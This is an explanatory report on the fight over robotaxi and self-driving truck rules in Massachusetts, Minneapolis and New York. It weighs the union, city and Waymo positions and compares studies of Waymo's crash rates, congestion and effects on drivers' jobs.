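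That governor will be Xavier Becerra, a Democrat who won the November 2026 election (Trageser, 2026, *Xavier Becerra beats Trump-backed Steve Hilton in California governor's race*). He takes office in January 2027 and has no known public position on driverless vehicles. He will have to address the subject early, because his administration inherits the Teamsters' lawsuit. *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes the case as a test of how the next governor balances labor against the tech industry.

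### Boston and the Massachusetts bills

In Massachusetts the dispute is about taxis as well as trucks. Two Boston city councilors, Erin Murphy and Henry Santana, proposed an ordinance in 2025 that would work in stages. Reason's *Union-Backed Boston Ordinance Would Require Drivers in Driverless Waymos*, an article in a libertarian magazine that opposes the idea, sets them out:

1. The city bars commercial AVs while an advisory committee studies their effects on traffic and employment.
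2. The committee, made up of city officials and union representatives, advises the mayor on whether to allow AVs at all. The Teamsters, the App Drivers Union, the Greater Boston Labor Council and the local food workers' union would each have a seat.
3. The mayor may then create permits, but every permit must require a human safety operator.

The third stage undercuts the first, because the ordinance would forbid a driverless service even if the committee found that driverless cars were safer than taxis and eliminated few jobs. According to Reason, the committee also has no seats for passengers or the companies. A Waymo spokesman, Ethan Teicher, said Boston would be banning AVs "based entirely on vibes," according to Insurance Journal. That is unfair, since the proposal begins with a study, but it is a reasonable complaint about the rule against driverless service, which would apply whatever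 the study found.

The council held a hearing in October 2025, and a new coalition called Labor United Against Waymo rallied outside. In their account, the Teamsters say the study would guide future rules, but they do not mention that the proposal already includes the operator requirement. Councilors expected more hearings before a vote, and the full council does not appear to have voted since. The delay does the unions little harm, because Massachusetts has no law that lets Waymo run a driverless service in Boston.

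Two pairs of identical bills in the state legislature would change that law in opposite directions. The Teamsters support S.2393/H.3669 and call S.2379/H.3634 a Waymo-sponsored bill. The left column below follows the text of S.2393/H.3669, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to the safety of autonomous vehicles* (2025), and the right column follows Reason's description of S.2379/H.3634.

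| | S.2393/H.3669 | S.2379/H.3634 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backed by | Teamsters | Waymo |
| AVs under 10,000 pounds | Human safety operator required to carry passengers or goods | No person required |
| AVs of 10,000 pounds or more | Same requirement | Human driver required |
| Other conditions | Federal vehicle standards; operator must meet state and federal qualifications | State registration and safety performance standards |
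| City rules | No provision | State law preempts them |

Waymo's bill would give the Teamsters roughly the rule on heavy vehicles that Newsom twice vetoed in California. Waymo has set trucking aside, so it gives up little by offering this. The union turned the offer down because the bill would also allow driverless taxis in Massachusetts and rule out a Boston ordinance. The union's own bill goes further than AB 316 or AB 2286 did, because it covers vehicles of every weight and requires no later report on whether operators are still necessary.

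Neither bill has become law, and the campaign has spread to Boston's neighbor Cambridge. Drivers' unions rallied there in October 2026, and several groups warned the Transportation Committee about the economic and safety risks of autonomous vehicles (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*).

### Minneapolis

Minneapolis came closest to requiring a person in a robotaxi. Waymo has been testing there since last winter with people at the wheel, but does not yet carry customers. The state legislature debated rules for AVs in the spring of 2026 and passed none. Council members then wrote an ordinance requiring every robotaxi to have a licensed driver, paid at least the minimum wage, in the driver's seat as a monitor. It also required companies to get a city license. The ordinance would have taken effect in October 2027, which its supporters said left time to study and adjust the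 rules.

Robin Wonsley, one of its main supporters, argued that the city needed basic protection while it worked on fuller regulation. This argument had more force because most of Minnesota's rideshare drivers are immigrants (61%, according to a 2024 state study).

Some of the sharpest opposition came from blind riders. Jennifer Dunnam, who leads the National Federation of the Blind of Minnesota, told a public hearing that human drivers often refuse passengers with guide dogs, and that robotaxis would help. She said she understood the worry about jobs but opposed a blanket prohibition to protect them. Council member Linea Palmisano thought the city should regulate how a new business operates rather than protect a particular job.

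The council adopted the ordinance 7-6 on 1 October 2026, according to the timeline in Mill City Hall's *Waymo, Big Tech and Democracy* (2026), a podcast by two former council members and a local activist. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it the next day. He said that requiring a driver in a driverless car makes no sense and that Minneapolis is open to new technology, as KYMA's *Minneapolis Mayor vetoes new robotaxi rules* (2026) reported. His office had already called the ordinance "a back door ban" and said it would bait the state into preempting the city, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026).

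In March the City of Minneapolis (2026) had written to a House committee to oppose a bill that would have stopped every city in the state from regulating AVs. Frey wanted the state to take the lead on regulation, and he had reason to fear that a strict ordinance would persuade legislators to preempt local rules altogether. It was also unclear whether Minneapolis had the legal power to pass such an ordinance.

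On 15 October the council voted 7-5 to override him, with one member absent. It needed nine votes.

Frey and Newsom, both Democrats, each rejected a measure that labor wanted and said that another body should write the rules. Newsom's argument was stronger because the DMV had regulated AV testing for about nine years when he vetoed AB 316, and California's ban on heavy AVs stayed in place until the new rules were ready. Minnesota has no rules for driverless cars, so Frey's veto left Minneapolis with neither an ordinance nor a state law to rely on. But the ordinance Frey vetoed would have prevented Waymo from running a driverless taxi service, so his charge of an indirect ban fits that measure better than it would have fitted California's truck bills.

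Newsom's opponents had enough votes to override him but did not try, while Frey's opponents on the Minneapolis City Council tried and fell two votes short. Wonsley said after the vote that her side would try again, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). That same week, the council in neighboring St. Paul told its planning commission to study AVs and suggest rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protections.

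## New York's refusal and the evidence on safety and jobs

Waymo still tests its software in Minneapolis with a person at the wheel. It could do the same in New York City for about seven months, until the city let Waymo's permit lapse.

The permit dates from August 2025, when Eric Adams was mayor. Waymo ran eight cars in Manhattan below 112th Street and in Downtown Brooklyn, each with a trained specialist behind the wheel, according to Vital City, a New York policy journal. They could not pick up passengers. The city's transportation department reported no collisions. Waymo filed 10 reports and met with the department more than 20 times, according to Khalifeh (2026), in *Are Tesla’s Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*

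In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a pilot program for driverless taxis, but only outside New York City. According to New York State's memorandum on her budget bill, the state's commissioner of motor vehicles would have approved or refused each company. Applicants would have had to show local support, according to Land Line's *New York tees up autonomous vehicle expansion as Texas races ahead*. Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026) adds that municipalities could have opted in and that each company would have paid a $1 million fee.

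The pilot would have lasted about a year, starting a year after enactment and ending on 1 April 2028. That would be too short to justify spending $1 million unless it led to a larger service, and both sides assumed it would lead to one in New York City. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the pilot a chance to "grow more fans," according to Transport Topics' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026). Bhairavi Desai, who heads the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, said Waymo would hardly settle for a couple of cars in Rochester.

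Hochul withdrew the proposal on 19 February, and her spokesman said the support "was not there." The timing surprised people in Albany because neither house had yet published its response to her budget. Assembly member Karines Reyes, who opposed the plan, said her colleagues had not met to discuss it. New York law already bars driverless service, so opponents did not need a vote to keep it out. The budget act that followed, published by the New York State Assembly, changes how long the state's testing law lasts but leaves out the taxi pilot.

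The city permit expired on 31 March. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January, has shown no eagerness to revive it, according to Zipper's *Cities Like NYC Shouldn't Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (2026). *The Moon Before Manhattan*, from the industry newsletter The Road to Autonomy, reports that Waymo has kept its eight cars on the streets with people driving them. Some of these drivers have received traffic tickets. Waymo told Streetsblog NYC (2026) that its partners had hired the drivers and that it would review the violations.

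### Tesla's cars needed no permit

In September 2026 New Yorkers began to notice Tesla's Cybercabs in Manhattan and Brooklyn. Tesla had not told the city they were coming, and transportation officials contacted the company only after seeing the cars on the road.

The city says Tesla needs no permit because it is testing a "Level 2" system, which assists a driver who must always watch the road and be ready to take over. Waymo's system is "Level 4," which means it can do all the driving under set conditions. Both cars steer themselves with a person in the driver's seat, so they would look much the same to a pedestrian.

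The distinction makes some sense because a Level 2 car has a responsible human driver who is covered by existing traffic law. But a supervisor can stop paying attention in either car, and the city gets reports only from the company with the more capable system. Bruce Schaller, a transportation analyst, speculated that Tesla may be copying Uber, which built a customer base in New York before regulators could limit it. Tesla was not yet selling rides there in September, and if it removed the human driver, it would face the same state ban on driverless service as Waymo.

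### The taxi workers, the mayor and Waymo's allies

Desai's main argument is that robotaxis endanger taxi drivers' livelihoods. She told Nessen (2026), in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*, that Uber made drivers' working conditions worse, but robotaxis threaten "the idea of this job at all." She also rejects Hochul's attempt to treat the city separately from the rest of the state, arguing that drivers who lose work upstate would come to the city to find it.

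The taxi workers have other allies. At the first public meeting of a coalition of union members, Black churchgoers and worker organizers, the president of the city's main transit union local called AVs a "tsunami" (City & State, 2026). Street-safety groups also object. *Autonomous Vehicles Act with Caution* (Donahue, Lind and colleagues, 2026) cites Waymos in Austin that repeatedly failed to stop for school buses, and police in Atlanta who had no way to ticket a driverless car.

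Mamdani has indicated that he sides with taxi drivers on new rules, according to Futurism. On 19 November he nominated three worker advocates, Ligia Guallpa, Lorelei Salas and Felicia Singh, to the board of the Taxi and Limousine Commission, which regulates the city's taxis and ride-hailing cars. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Nominates Three Worker Advocates to Fight for Taxi Drivers* (2026) presents them as people who will lower drivers' costs and raise their pay, and does not mention robotaxis. The City Council still has to confirm them. If the state allows driverless taxis in the city, the board could influence the terms, unless the state law takes that power away.

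Waymo's supporters cite safety and access. Disability advocates want the service, and a business group in central New York argues that robotaxis could fill gaps in places too spread out for good public transit. In September a new nonprofit joined the campaign. One of its members, former City Council speaker Christine Quinn, points to a benefit that crash statistics don't measure. She argues that a cab without a driver is safer for vulnerable women, according to Ramsay (2026), in *Early Addition*.

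The Road to Autonomy reports that Waymo has spent more than $3 million lobbying city and state officials since 2019. SiliconANGLE's *New York reverses plans to allow robotaxis in major blow to Waymo* (2026) gives about $1.8 million for the governor and state lawmakers alone. The opponents' spending is harder to total. Uber supports the Independent Drivers Guild, which backs a bill to ban robotaxis. Uber also spent more than $3 million on advertisements for Hochul's car insurance proposal, which gave it goodwill with the governor, though the advertisements were not about robotaxis. Uber has funded the other side too, since it helps fund the Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby that criticized Hochul's withdrawal, as Kachwala notes.

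Waymo's allies in the legislature have tried both a broad bill and a narrow one. S344/A4910 would legalize AVs across the state, according to Open Plans' *Robotaxis in NYC*. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the vehicle and traffic law* (2026), introduced in May, would allow driverless cars only in Albany and Rensselaer counties, until July 2028, and would bar local rules on them. It would require a second type of sensor that can track obstacles if the cameras fail, which suits Waymo's cars, with their lidar and radar, much better than Tesla's. The legislature's two-year term expires at the end of 2026, so in January supporters will have to introduce new bills and opponents will have to reintroduce the ban that Reyes sponsored.

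### The Hunter College report

In July 2026 a research program at Hunter College, led by the former city traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz, published a study with Open Plans, a group that campaigns to reduce driving. The study compared Waymo's cars with New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts, the cars that robotaxis would mostly replace. This is a better test for New York than Waymo's usual comparison with the average driver.

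According to *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, Open Plans' press release for the study, Waymo had 67% fewer injury crashes per mile than the for-hire vehicles but 1.5 times their rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

The second result depended on three Waymo crashes. An opinion article in City Journal that favors robotaxis reports three crashes in 220 million driverless miles, against 16 in 1.75 billion miles for the for-hire vehicles. With one Waymo crash fewer, the two rates would have been about the same. In one of the three, a Tesla going 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo (Miller, 2026, *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*). That crash shows that the rate was a poor measure of Waymo's driving, though it would be unfair to exclude the crash without also excluding those that weren't the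 taxi drivers' fault.

Worse still, the study used two definitions of serious injury. Its for-hire figures came from the Taxi and Limousine Commission, which counts injuries that threaten life or are likely to cause long-term impairment. Its figures for all city traffic included fractures and concussions, so a broken leg could count in the citywide figures but not in the for-hire ones. Fifteen of the 16 serious or fatal for-hire crashes were fatal, which looked odd because the city as a whole had about 13 serious or fatal crashes for each fatal one. Applying that ratio to the for-hire fleet, City Journal estimated about 190 such crashes instead of 16.

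According to an editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026), the researchers retracted the safety analysis, citing discrepancies in the city's data and definitions. In their revised analysis, they found that Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes and 87% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than New York's for-hire vehicles over the same distance.

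City Journal's estimate also works out to about 87%, which is some evidence that the correction is right. The exact figure is still uncertain because Waymo has had so few serious crashes. The original report put the 95% range for Waymo's national rate at 0.003 to 0.040 per million miles. Even the top of that range is a little over a third of City Journal's estimate for the for-hire fleet, 0.11. The evidence that Waymo is safer is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

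Schwartz has since ridden in about a dozen Waymos in San Francisco and said he felt completely safe. He now expects robotaxis to become clearly safer than professional drivers, but worries about what happens when 10 companies compete in New York and some are less careful than Waymo.

### Waymo against the average driver

The newest independent study of Waymo's crashes comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The study excluded interstates and freeways because Waymo did not run driverless cars on them at the time.

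In those years AV companies had to report even minor scrapes to the federal government, while human drivers often reported nothing. To compare them fairly, the researchers read 736 incident descriptions covering several AV companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 22% of the incidents, including the doubtful cases. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

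Waymo's own figures cover more miles. Its researchers published a peer-reviewed study in 2025 that covered 56.7 million miles and found that its cars did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of 11 crash types. By June 2026, Waymo had reached 271.3 million driverless miles. The table converts the percentages into the number of crashes for every 100 that the comparison group would have over the same distance.

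| Source | Waymo's driverless miles | Compared with | Injury crashes | Serious or fatal crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunter College and Open Plans, revised | About 220 million | New York's for-hire vehicles | 38 | 13 |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | All drivers in four urban areas | 19 | Not given |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Average drivers, adjusted for the streets Waymo uses | 18 | 5 |

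A critic of Waymo, an insurers' institute and Waymo itself all find large reductions in crash rates. Their findings are not fully independent, because all three rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage figures, but the law requires the company to report crashes.

The choice of human benchmark matters most in San Francisco, the densest of these cities and the one most like New York. Teoh and colleagues put the rate for human drivers at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in a region that includes San Francisco and Oakland. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is higher, at 6.71, because it adds an estimate for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo would have about 24 injury crashes for every 100 by human drivers under the first benchmark and 10 under the second. Its advantage is large either way, but the more favorable figure is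 not a reliable forecast for New York.

Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury rate. In 31 of the 64 crashes in the institute's study, the Waymo had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. The lower rate is a real benefit only if the empty driving replaces other traffic rather than adding to it.

### What the crash rates leave out

All of these miles come from other cities. New York's own test ended without a reported collision, but it adds almost no evidence on safety. Waymo said it drove thousands of autonomous miles there, with a specialist ready to take over. By the original report's count, the city's for-hire vehicles have 2.15 injury crashes per million miles, or about one every 465,000 miles, so an ordinary taxi driver would probably have finished the test without an injury crash too.

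Crash rates also leave out blocked fire engines, stalled cars and congestion. Hunter and Open Plans estimated that Waymo's cars in California drive 0.71 miles empty for each mile with a passenger, compared with 0.49 for New York's Ubers and Lyfts. At those rates, replacing the Ubers and Lyfts one for one with Waymos would mean about 15% more driving for the same trips.

It could be worse than that, because Waymos in California spend 58% of their waiting time parked, and parking is scarce in New York. The study projects that if they could park for only 33% of that time, their empty miles would rise by 37% and total driving would be about a third higher than with Ubers and Lyfts. City Journal replies that trips in Manhattan are closer together, which would cut the empty miles, and that yellow taxis drive 1.43 miles empty for each mile with a passenger. Replacing yellow taxis with Waymos would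 reduce traffic even at California's rate of empty miles. Both sides are projecting, since Waymo has never carried passengers in New York.

Extra driving would reduce Waymo's safety gain, but most of it would remain. Waymo has 38 injury crashes for every 100 that human drivers have over the same distance. If it drove 15% more miles to provide the same passenger trips, the 38 would rise to about 44, and with a third more miles it would rise to about 50.

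The safety gain could disappear for people who would otherwise take the subway. An opinion article in Streetsblog NYC (2026) estimates that even if AVs cut the death rate in cars by 90%, they would still have about 65 deaths per 100 billion passenger miles, compared with 30 for public transit. Waymo's effect on safety in New York therefore depends heavily on whether its passengers switch from taxis, their own cars or the subway, and per-mile crash rates don't measure that.

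### Drivers' jobs and pay

Desai puts the number of professional drivers under the Taxi and Limousine Commission at 180,000. They work in a fleet of nearly 120,000 for-hire vehicles. These are counts of the people and cars exposed to competition, not estimates of jobs lost. Desai has also said that AVs will cost "hundreds of thousands of working-class families" their main income, according to Newsday. That is more than the 180,000 drivers under the commission, so it can't refer only to New York City's taxi and ride-hailing drivers.

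If Waymo sent all 20,000 cars it hopes to have by the end of 2027 to New York, they would equal about a sixth of the for-hire fleet. A robotaxi can work more hours than a driver, so each could take the work of more than one person. But Waymo has many other cities to serve, so its New York fleet would be far smaller for years.

California should have better evidence, since Waymo already gives about 357,000 rides a week there. If a full-time driver gives 80 rides a week, that equals the work of about 4,500 drivers. Taxi, Uber and Lyft drivers have probably lost less work than that, because some passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, taken a bus or stayed home. Nobody appears to have published a study of Waymo's effect on drivers' earnings in San Francisco, Los Angeles or Phoenix.

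The taxi workers rely instead on what happened when Uber arrived. The number of Ubers in New York grew to more than 80,000, and many taxi drivers were left with crushing debts on their medallions. This history is fair evidence that a new service can ruin people who borrowed to enter the old one. It is weaker evidence of how many jobs are at risk, because Uber created driving work while taking passengers from taxis, and Waymo needs no drivers.

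Drivers' pay would probably fall before jobs disappeared, because the same drivers would be competing for fewer passengers. The city is well placed to detect such a fall because the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (2026) reviews drivers' pay and congestion when it decides whether to issue more for-hire licenses. Its latest review covers February 2025 to January 2026, when Waymo carried no passengers in the city, so it could be the baseline for measuring any later effect.
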